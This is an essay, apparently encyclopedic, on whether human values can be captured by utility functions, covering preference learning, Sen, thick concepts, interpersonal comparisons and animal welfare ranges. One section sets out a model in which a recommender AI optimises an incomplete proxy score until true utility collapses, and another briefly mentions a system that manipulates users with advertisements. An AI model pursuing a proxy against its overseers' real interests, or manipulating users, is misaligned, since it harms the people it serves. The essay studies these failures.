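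Stuart Armstrong's own solution, which he describes in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), is to examine how people think. He assumes that people's preferences are in the mental models they use to compare situations. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema might imagine going alone or with a friend and label the second as better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it concerns one small difference and ignores the rest of the world. He aims to identify many such preferences and combine them into one utility function. By default, his method adds up preferences about the world, but it uses a more cautious way of combining preferences about what kind of person to be, so that none of these loses too much. People's preferences about their own preferences can override these defaults.

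Looking inside Alice's brain provides new evidence, because she might reach the same decision through different processes, either calculating the odds from the cards or judging Bob's manner. But an observer would still have to interpret which brain activity represents the odds and which represents "better". Armstrong thinks the greatest difficulty is that people have no preferences about many situations they have never considered. He wants a single utility function partly to prevent losses like those in the money pump, but Nadia could avoid them without completing her ranking.

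### Is prediction enough?

Perhaps nobody needs to know which reading of Maya is right. A café owner who wants to know how many people will walk through the park can use any reading, since they all make the same predictions. Developers of language models are similarly practical. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they mostly aim to improve a model's performance at particular skills, and don't measure how well it matches specific values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that learning from human comparisons can produce useful behaviour even though the data only partly determine the reward function.

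This is a good answer for the café owner, but not for a council deciding whether to close the park. Closing it would harm Maya if she is competent and benefit her if she is perverse. Developers avoid the worst errors because people test their systems and complain about bad results, but those people rely on their own assumptions about what others want. Such assumptions are needed even when a reward function fits the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person has some chance of choosing each available act, some set of rewards will always make the standard model fit, even if the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, so the fitted rewards may not be the person's own.

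Predictions can also fail when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's beliefs about the world, and therefore its possible actions in a new situation, can be worked out from its past behaviour. If Maya goes through the park because she wrongly thinks it is quicker, looking at a map could change her route. Another danger is that the system making the predictions may influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

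### Is there a utility function to find?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how to make AI systems do what people want, thinks that talk of "the human's utility function" is misleading. People are made of atoms and have no built-in utility function. We attribute preferences to people, including ourselves, because this is a convenient way to model them, and we can do it in several ways, so there is no correct function for a machine to learn. Steiner recommends working instead on a process of inference that people have reason to trust, which includes giving them ways to tell the machine what they want.

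The point about atoms doesn't establish much on its own. Storms are made of molecules, and no molecule has a storm attached to it, but a forecaster can still be wrong about where a storm is. Steiner's argument depends on the claim that several models of a person are equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann's result strongly supports this claim if a model only has to be simple and fit behaviour, but supports it less if, as Lewis thought, a good model must also attribute reasonable desires and familiar mistakes to the person.

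Some differences would probably remain even then. One sensible model might treat Maya's mornings by the canal as errors and another as a taste for variety. But every sensible model implies that she doesn't want to be hit by a bus. We could keep all the utility functions that sensible models support, as we did with Nadia's two, and say that Maya prefers one option to another when all of them rank it higher. A machine could then warn her about the traffic without deciding whether her mornings by the canal were errors.

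## Does a formal statement of preferences leave out what people value?

A complete and correct ranking of everything Maya could choose would predict her choices, but several philosophers think it would leave out much of what she values. It might put visiting her grandmother above going to the cinema without recording whether she visits for pleasure or out of duty, or what she thinks is good about visiting.

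### Choosing against one's own interest

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's choices, her interests and her idea of what ought to be done. These can differ because people care about others in more than one way. If hearing that a government tortures prisoners makes you feel sick, and you try to stop it for that reason, you act from what Sen calls sympathy, and ending the torture makes you better off. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to try to stop it, you act from commitment.

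Sympathy fits easily into the standard theory, since other people's welfare becomes one of the things that affect yours. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, therefore calls sympathy less seditious than commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another available to her.

An economist can answer that a utility function doesn't have to measure welfare, so a woman who gives up her weekends to campaign against torture can still rank campaigning first. Sen replies that if "preference" means whatever a person chooses, then anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she is a saint or a miser. The ranking can record the campaigner's choice, but an official who used it to measure her welfare would wrongly conclude that she campaigns because it improves her life.

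Some commitments also make it hard to rank the options. In a 1993 paper, Sen described a guest who wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. No ranking of the slices fits both choices. We can restore a ranking by treating "a medium slice that is the largest on offer" and "a medium slice that isn't" as different options, but that puts his rule of politeness into the description of the options.

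Sen's own remedy was a richer formal object, a ranking of preference rankings. A man who loves meat may wish he liked vegetarian food more, which means he ranks another set of preferences above his own. A ranking of rankings captures some of what a single ranking leaves out, so Sen's objection is mostly to using one ranking for everything.

### Valuing one thing because of another

A ranking may also leave out how a person's values depend on each other. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu jab. She values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function can give a number to each of these outcomes, but de Font-Reaulx argues that it can't represent that she values one because she values the other.

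The proposed alternative is a network of causes and effects, as Miriam believes them to be, with a formula for working out the value of each outcome:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here *r*(*o*) is the value that outcome *o* has for its own sake. The impact of *o* on another outcome *x*ᵢ is how much *o* changes the value Miriam expects from *x*ᵢ. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 10 per cent without the jab and 4 per cent with it. Her expected loss is 10 without the jab and 4 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her, although it has no value for its own sake. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the value of being vaccinated falls to 0.

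This structure lets us predict values that a person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he presumably values his health. A program that infers from Miriam's jab that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself would have no basis for suggesting other ways to avoid the flu, such as a mask.

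However, a complete ranking contains more of this structure than de Font-Reaulx allows. Suppose Miriam compares being vaccinated and free of flu with being unvaccinated and free of flu. If she wants the vaccine only as protection, she will be indifferent between them, ignoring the sore arm. Someone who also thought vaccination was a civic duty would prefer the first. So a utility function over combinations of outcomes can distinguish the two people, and Miriam's beliefs about risk explain why she still wants the vaccine.

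Other reasons are harder to recover. Suppose Ruth and Omar rank all possible courses of events in the same way, and both put those that involve lying near the bottom. Ruth is convinced by an argument of Kant's, while Omar thinks that lying shows contempt for the listener. If somebody finds a mistake in Kant's argument, Ruth may change her ranking and Omar won't. We can't include this difference by describing the courses of events more fully, because Kant's argument is sound in all of them or in none.

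Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar point about societies. If we look only at preferences, a society that came to reject slavery changed its ranking, just as it might when fashions change. We need to know its reasons to tell whether the change was an improvement. Two groups that rank free speech differently might also find a compromise if each knew the other's reasons.

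### Thick concepts

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the name "preferentist" for an approach that combines four claims:

- People's choices come close to maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
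- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections concern human error and options that people can't rank, and these don't apply to a complete and correct ranking. But they also object that "preference" is a thin concept. A thin concept, such as "good" or "better", evaluates something without describing it much, while a thick concept, such as "cruel" or "honest", does both. The philosopher Bernard Williams popularised this distinction in 1985. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples of thick concepts include beauty, humour and health.

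Suppose a hospital patient prefers one of his two nurses because only she draws the curtain before washing him and asks before touching him. A ranking of his preferences records only that he prefers her to the other nurse. Someone who understands that he cares about his dignity can also guess that he would hate to hear doctors discuss him as if he weren't there. A complete ranking would include that preference, but nobody ever gets a complete ranking, and the concept of dignity helps us infer many of the missing preferences from the few we know.

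One reply is to treat thick concepts as inputs to a utility function, which might add weighted scores for dignity and comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that applying these concepts takes too much reasoning for us to treat them as simple features. To judge whether somebody was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the help made it easier. This is a good objection to simple scores but not to utility functions in general, because a function can depend on any amount of reasoning.

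Their own model of how people decide has three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept that seems relevant, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Weighing may produce a ranking, possibly with gaps, and the model can also store her reasons for the trade-offs. In this model, people work out their preferences from their values, as Slovic's experiments on prices and choices also suggested. The model is still formal, but it represents more than a ranking does.

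### Can anyone write down good judgement?

John McDowell (1979) raised an objection that looks more sweeping. In *Virtue and Reason*, he argued that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully we write rules for being kind, applying them mechanically will eventually seem wrong in some case. For example, a rule to comfort friends who are crying needs an exception for friends who want to be alone, and then another for those who say they want to be alone but hope somebody will stay.

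McDowell argued that a kind person's judgements don't have to follow a deeper principle to avoid being arbitrary. He used an example from Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule for interpreting the first, but he could misunderstand that too. People agree about sums partly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell thought that if this is good enough for arithmetic, we shouldn't demand more of kindness.

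McDowell also had an explanation for why people sometimes run out of moral arguments. The lecture handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) describes his criticism of a "deductive paradigm", which holds that principles settle every case and that anyone reduced to saying "You just don't see it" hasn't been clever enough. He thought we should give up this picture if some cases are genuinely hard.

Even if McDowell is right that no list of rules captures kindness, a function still might. A function only has to give one output for each input, and nobody has to be able to state the rule that connects them. If a kind person would reach a definite verdict in every situation, her verdicts form a function. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to explain how, and trained neural networks can recognise faces too, using millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of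 rules. The pupil example supports the same point, because a pocket calculator reliably adds 2 without sharing anyone's sense of how to go on.

McDowell could answer that the calculator's results are correct only by the standards of people who can add. In the same way, many functions fit all the verdicts that kind people have given so far but give different results for the next case, and it takes a kind person to tell which result is right. This is a good reason to keep checking a network's judgements against people's, but not to think that a network can't make the right ones.

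The evidence about actual networks is limited. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The chatbots could identify values such as human dignity when the task required only matching familiar patterns, but failed in ambiguous situations where they had to understand people's intentions and the effects of their actions. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the failures are weak evidence about what a network could represent.

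McDowell also claimed that for a fully virtuous person, the demands of a situation silence competing reasons instead of outweighing them. This is a bigger problem for rankings. Suppose two people find a wallet and both return it. One badly wants the money but decides that honesty matters more. The other doesn't see the money as any reason to keep the wallet. Both would return it however much it contained, so their rankings of the outcomes could be identical, although many people would see an important difference in their characters.

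### A utility function for everything

Defenders of utility functions can answer most of these objections by changing what the function ranks. If it assigns numbers to complete histories, including people's thoughts and motives, then "she returned the wallet without being tempted" and "she returned it after resisting temptation" are different histories and can have different utilities. Such a function also avoids the limits of summed rewards.

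The problem is that a utility function can be made to fit any sequence of choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We could suppose she likes apples more than oranges, but we could also assign a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. That function fits her behaviour perfectly, and a similar one would have fitted if she had bought twelve lemons. It doesn't explain why she bought the apples or help us predict what she would buy from a different shop.

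The reply shows that numbers can encode almost any pattern of choice. According to the rejoinder, this achieves little, because a utility function can explain something only if it rules some patterns out, for instance by depending on only a few features of each history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that every formal representation faces this problem, including the ones they prefer. A list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe could express nearly anything, but it would be impossibly long and would give little help with a new choice.

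Somebody therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes may count. In 1991 John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, it can matter whether a slice of cake is the largest on offer, because good manners give the guest a reason to care, but the pattern on the plate normally can't matter. This stops the theory from being empty. But the judgement of what it is rational to care about has to come from outside the theory, and it probably needs concepts such as rudeness.

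Edelman and colleagues find the same dependence in attempts to correct preferences. Some economists propose ignoring choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but a preference ranking doesn't indicate which choices those are.

### What leaving something out can cost

If a ranking is only used to predict what people will buy, it may not matter much that it omits their reasons. The risks are greater when a machine acts on an incomplete description of what someone wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot receives a score, or proxy, that depends on a smaller number of them, *J*. The robot then changes the world to increase the score.

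Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, but users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't total more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and quality into the score.

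Suppose all four amounts must be at least zero, and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. As it moves resources towards the attributes in its score, the results could be:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
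| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit, because revenue and quality were too low. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising while true utility falls, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. This illustrates the model's simplest theorem, that every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the robot settles on a final state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still take from it to raise the score.

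With these numbers the damage is limited, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. In the main theorem it isn't. Suppose there are only two attributes, *x* and *y*, whose sum can't exceed zero, and true utility is

$$U = (1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y}).$$

Starting with both at zero, *U* is 0. If the score contains only *x*, the robot raises *x* and lowers *y*. When they reach 1 and −1, *U* is about −1.1, and at 3 and −3 it is about −18. The extra *x* can never add more than 1 to utility, but the loss from lowering *y* has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer leaves out. The assumptions are:

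- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- The score rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed the score as high as it can, and nobody corrects it or switches it off.
- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or makes the person worse off.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

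Real systems often don't meet all of these conditions. Attributes can also help each other for a while, as when happier users stay longer and see more advertisements. The model therefore shows what makes an incomplete goal dangerous, not that every incomplete goal is. If a robot can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, a suitable score will rise only when the outcome really improves. Regular correction can also help. If the robot doesn't waste resources and the designer keeps changing the score to include what currently matters most, each small step improves the outcome until too many attributes matter equally. In the model, combining both methods leads to the best possible outcome.

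The model assumes that the person has a complete utility function, so it can't show that human values can't be formally represented. It does show why a designer should worry about values she can't measure or put into words. For example, if a machine that washes hospital patients is scored on cleanliness and speed but not on dignity, drawing the curtain won't raise its score.

### Richer models

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how 94 papers on giving AI systems human values treat those values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They classed the treatment of values as thin in 66 per cent of the papers and thick in 3 per cent.

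The figures for thin and thick are unreliable, because the annotators agreed on that question only about 53 per cent of the time. Smart and colleagues also began with four influential papers, mostly about training models on human comparisons, and chose the rest from papers that cited them, so the heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. They add that anyone who uses this method is committed to seeing values as individual, unchanging and of a single kind. That goes too far, since a utility function can rank outcomes by how a whole community fares and can summarise many different values. But they are right that researchers should explain what they are trying to represent. They look to psychology and anthropology for better accounts of value and don't offer a formal model.

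Edelman and colleagues think preferences and plain text are both too loose, and they want to add structure. For example, a chatbot told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse to help so that he learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They propose "thick models of value", which limit what counts as a value without dictating which values people should have. A model might exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as getting rich, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, and use that value to decide when one should take priority over the other.

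Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried on 500 Americans and described in a 2024 paper. One question was how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, rather than asking which advice they preferred. Participants then judged which of these values were wiser in the situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a graph. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but the interviews are meant to get past slogans such as "follow Biblical teachings", and some believers may sincerely value following those teachings most.

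Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as being a good assistant, rather than aim for a complete model of anyone's values. They think the people affected should negotiate those standards. In Li's medical example, nurses may concentrate on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, though both should respect the patient's autonomy. A system that merged their preferences could miss these differences. Role-based standards seem easier to agree on than a ranking of everything. But people have often agreed on roles that treated others badly, and animals such as octopuses can't take part in the negotiation.

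Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, proposes instead to leave most values unstated, arguing that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for rejecting options that could kill them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Human values grew out of such mechanisms, which work in different situations and don't combine into a single number. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write a complete utility function, but that language models absorb many unstated values from human writing.

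Part of the argument is that there are too many possibilities to evaluate. Heylighen estimates that chess alone has about 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. But chess programs beat every human player by assigning numbers to positions, without checking every sequence. A function for judging options can therefore be useful even though nobody can work out all the consequences of every option. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, but this doesn't measure how good the continuation is, since a familiar excuse may be more probable than an honest admission.

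Heylighen's proposal can include values that people have never managed to express, but nobody can easily inspect what a network has learned. People can read and dispute a graph of values, but it contains only what participants could put into words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using what a language model has learned about concepts such as helpfulness within an explicit model of how a person evaluates her options. Most of this work is at an early stage, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

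## Can value be measured on one scale across minds?

A utility function that captured everything a person values would still describe only that person. Suppose Ana and her friend Ben want to spend an evening together. As before, Ana would most like to work on a proof and least like to go for a walk, with a concert in between, while Ben has the opposite ranking. If each person's worst evening gets 0 and best evening gets 1, their utilities might be:

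| | Proof | Concert | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total if we double Ana's numbers | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total if we double Ben's numbers | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale, so we can double Ana's or Ben's numbers without changing any choice either of them would make. If we double Ana's, the proof has the highest total, but if we double Ben's instead, the walk does.

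Rescaling can never put the concert first, because its total is at most 0.9 times the number for whichever best evening scores higher. But choosing between the proof and the walk requires deciding whether Ana prefers the proof more strongly than Ben prefers the walk, and their separate choices don't settle that.

### Gains, levels and rankings

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with a man who can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain from the ticket, but not how happy they are overall. Utilitarians also need to compare only gains, because they rank outcomes by total utility. Adding 1 to one person's utility in every outcome raises every total by 1 and leaves the ranking the same.

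Other moral theories need to compare levels of utility. John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, and in some early versions of his theory "worst-off" seemed to mean having the lowest utility. By that standard, the concert is the best evening on the original numbers, because the worse-off friend gets 0.3 from it and 0 from either the proof or the walk. If we add 1 to Ben's numbers, the worse-off friend gets 1 from the proof, 0.6 from the concert and 0 from the walk, so the proof becomes best.

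Harsanyi points out that comparing people's levels of well-being is connected to comparing their gains. If Ana is exactly as well off with the proof as Ben is on the walk, and as well off on the walk as Ben is with the proof, then the difference in well-being between her two evenings must equal the difference between his. Anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and can compare levels can therefore compare gains too.

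One could try to avoid both comparisons by using only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, any such rule that meets three conditions follows one particular person's strict preferences every time. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for society. It must put one option above another if everybody does, and it must compare two options using only how people rank those two.

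The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives an example of what preference rankings leave out. Peter is rich and Paul is destitute, and a reform would take some of Peter's money and give it to Paul. Paul wants the reform and Peter doesn't. Suppose instead that Paul is rich and Peter is destitute, and the reform would still take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Their preferences are the same as before. Anyone who judges only by these rankings has to treat the two reforms alike. If we could compare what each man gains or loses, we could distinguish between the reforms.

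### Robbins's objection

Many English economists used to think they could compare utility between people. They argued that the more money a person has, the less another pound is worth to him, so a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving it from the rich man to the poor one raises total utility. Robbins (1932) objected that the premise is about how one person values successive pounds, so it can't show how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

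Robbins argued that if we disagree about whether a man prefers bread to beer at certain prices, we can ask him, or put both in front of him and watch what he chooses. But asking can't settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, because each man might insist that his own satisfaction is greater, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that a blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. If a member of a high caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as people of a lower caste, we could mock him or be angry, but we couldn't prove him wrong. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative" and have no place in pure science.

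Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, as a convention that makes for a stable society. He denied only that economists had discovered this equality. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he said his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod had slender practical implications.

He seems right that choices alone can't establish a common scale. But his standard of proof would also rule out knowing that the neighbour feels anything. People infer that others feel pain from their bodies and behaviour, and the same evidence bears on how much pain they feel. For example, a man with a crushed leg is almost certainly suffering more than a man with a stubbed toe. The high-caste man's claim that his pleasures are ten times as great looks much weaker once we ask him what difference in his nervous system could make them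 so.

### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi's answer to Robbins relies on this kind of evidence. Ben, who hates curry, shouldn't estimate Ana's enjoyment of one by imagining how he would like it. He should imagine being Ana, with her tastes and upbringing. In Harsanyi's notation, the utility that person *i* gets from a situation is

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where *A*ᵢ stands for the person's circumstances and resources, and *R*ᵢ lists everything about the person's genes, education and experience that affects how they respond. Harsanyi calls *V* an extended utility function. It is the same for everybody, because *R*ᵢ already includes all the relevant differences between people. If two people had the same characteristics and the same circumstances, they would have the same utility.

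*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes the observer in this model as completely taking over the other person's preferences, and connects this with Harsanyi's similarity postulate. The idea resembles Hyslop's defence of the argument from analogy, which assumes that like causes have like effects. Harsanyi admits that nobody knows the exact form of *V* and that people will make mistakes, especially about those from other cultures. But a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

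Harsanyi had already explained how such comparisons could enter moral judgement. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he derived a measure of social welfare that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Ana and Ben it would be

$$W = a\,u_{\text{Ana}} + b\,u_{\text{Ben}}.$$

Doubling *a* has the same effect as doubling Ana's numbers, so the whole problem of comparison now lies in choosing *a* and *b*. Harsanyi argued that these weights can have an objective basis if we know enough about the individuals, but otherwise depend on value judgements.

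Arrow considered a more cautious version, which he called extended sympathy. It uses judgements such as "it is better to be Ana at a concert than Ben working on a proof", and treats a person's characteristics as part of the situation, like wealth. Harsanyi cites Arrow's *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice* (1978) for the reading in which *V* only ranks such combinations of person and situation. We could then compare how well off two people are, but not how much each would gain from a change. This would help someone who wants to benefit the worst-off, but the man with the Mozart ticket couldn't use it to work out which friend would gain most.

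### Minds built differently

Harsanyi's method works best between people who are alike. His example of a hard case is a group who claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy. He may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Someone who has never enjoyed mathematics has much the same problem when Ana describes the pleasure of finding a proof. Harsanyi thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, which is plausible for decisions that affect only humans. But decisions about farming, fishing and research depend on how much animals suffer, and animals differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

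*V* could in principle cover an octopus if *R* included facts about its nervous system, but it would be hard to find out what *V* is for those values of *R*. People learn something about how human characteristics affect enjoyment because their own characteristics change during their lives. A man who has lost his sense of smell can remember how dinner used to taste, and a woman who has learned to like opera can remember being bored by it. Nobody has a similar memory of being an octopus. If each species needed its own psychological law, combining those laws into one function *V* would only change the notation and would not give us a common scale.

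*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* also objects that Harsanyi ignores the limits of personal identity. A spectator may be unable to acquire some of another person's characteristics without ceasing to be herself, in which case she can't fully imagine being that person. This is plausibly true of a person and an octopus, since a creature with an octopus's brain and no human memories would hardly be her. The paper proposes using sympathy instead, meaning care and concern for someone, which doesn't require her to imagine being them. She could ask which of two situations she would want for the octopus for its own sake.

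This avoids the problem about identity and explains how people make judgements about their pets and babies. But sympathy may be a poor way to compare species. Many people feel more for a puppy than for a crab with an equally serious injury, partly because of the puppy's face. The paper allows different spectators to have different extended preferences, so it gives up the single scale that Harsanyi wanted.

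### Giving everyone the same range

A formal rule can avoid these judgements. The zero-one rule gives every mind's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. The original numbers for Ana and Ben already follow this rule, and the proof and the walk tie. Another rule, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended in 2020, gives every mind's utilities the same variance. It divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers spread around their average. The standard deviations are about 0.411 for Ana and 0.419 for Ben, so the proof wins narrowly, scoring 1/0.411, or about 2.43, against 1/0.419, or about 2.39, for the walk.

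Ana's victory can be reversed by adding an option that neither she nor Ben would choose. Suppose we add a lecture, which Ana would like only as much as the walk and Ben as much as the concert. The spreads become about 0.424 for Ana and 0.367 for Ben, so the proof now scores 2.36 and the walk wins with 2.72. The zero-one rule has a similar weakness. If we add a trip to Paris that Ana would like twice as much as the proof, measured from the walk, all her other numbers fall by half and the walk beats the proof. We could fix the set of options in advance, for instance by including everything possible, but then we would have to decide what counts as possible for each mind.

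Both rules also exclude by stipulation a case Robert Nozick described in 1974. His utility monster gets far more utility from resources than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, a utilitarian should give the monster the apple, and perhaps everything else. Nozick intended this as an objection to utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied that people can't really imagine a being whose life is worth a million times as much as a very happy human life, so their reaction to the monster is unreliable.

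If every mind is assigned the same range, there can be no utility monster, because no creature's greatest joy counts for more than anyone else's. But if a creature's worst possible experience is a slight itch, that itch would count as much as the worst agony a human can suffer. This is hard to accept if the numbers are supposed to measure welfare. The rule is much more reasonable if they are supposed to give each person an equal say in where to spend the evening, just as one vote each is reasonable even when some voters care more about the result.

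### Estimating the range for animals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how much welfare ranges differ between animals. It defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in at a given time. In *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, it multiplies this range by lifespan to get the animal's total capacity for welfare. The project assumes that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

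There is no agreed measure of how intense a feeling is, so the researchers began with theories of what feelings are for, such as helping an animal learn or letting it compare options on a common scale. They used these theories to identify over 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings. One is reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing something that used to bring a reward and switches to something else. The researchers searched the scientific literature for these traits in 11 farmed species and combined the results from several models. They then adjusted the results for the probability that each animal feels anything and for how fast its experience might run. They estimated that speed from the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal, though they give this rate only about a 40 per cent chance of roughly tracking the speed of experience.

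Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives the results as fractions of the human range. Some of them are:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

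The chicken's 0.332 concerns the intensity of feelings at a moment and leaves out lifespan, so it doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens. The figures are meant for comparing improvements. Suppose a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, and moving hens out of cages raises their average welfare from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 each. A year in full health is worth 50 to a person, so a year of the better housing for 40 hens equals one healthy human year. If a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1 instead, her range would still be 10, but the same reduction in misery, from half to a quarter of its maximum, would be worth 2.25, and 23 hens would be enough.

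Someone who wants to maximise expected welfare should use the average estimate, not the median, and the two can be far apart. The shrimp's median welfare range is 0.031, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its range is at least 1.149, which alone contributes more than 0.057 to the average. High estimates can therefore raise the average well above the median, and they are the hardest to check.

Critics can object that counting traits doesn't measure intensity, since an animal with half as many of the listed traits may feel pain just as strongly. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it scored most traits as present or absent though many come in degrees, and that it found few reports of animals lacking a trait, perhaps because scientists seldom look. It treated missing evidence as a reason for lower estimates. It also finds it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but kept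 the result because it had no principled way to adjust the scores. It left out a model that gave animals and humans equal ranges, partly because people might accuse it of favouring animals, though the risk of that accusation isn't evidence against the model.

The assumption that only feelings matter may be less of a problem. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, so choosing a different theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. The organisation calls its numbers placeholders, which seems fair. They are more useful for showing that a thousandfold difference needs a defence than for choosing between estimates of 0.2 and 0.4.

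### Digital minds

Artificial minds, if there are any, could differ from people even more than shrimps do. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered digital minds that might turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans can. Such minds might need less energy, run faster, or have longer and more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom call them "super-beneficiaries" and also use Nozick's term, "utility monster". Parfit's reply is weaker against such minds, because people may one day be able to build them even if they can't imagine them.

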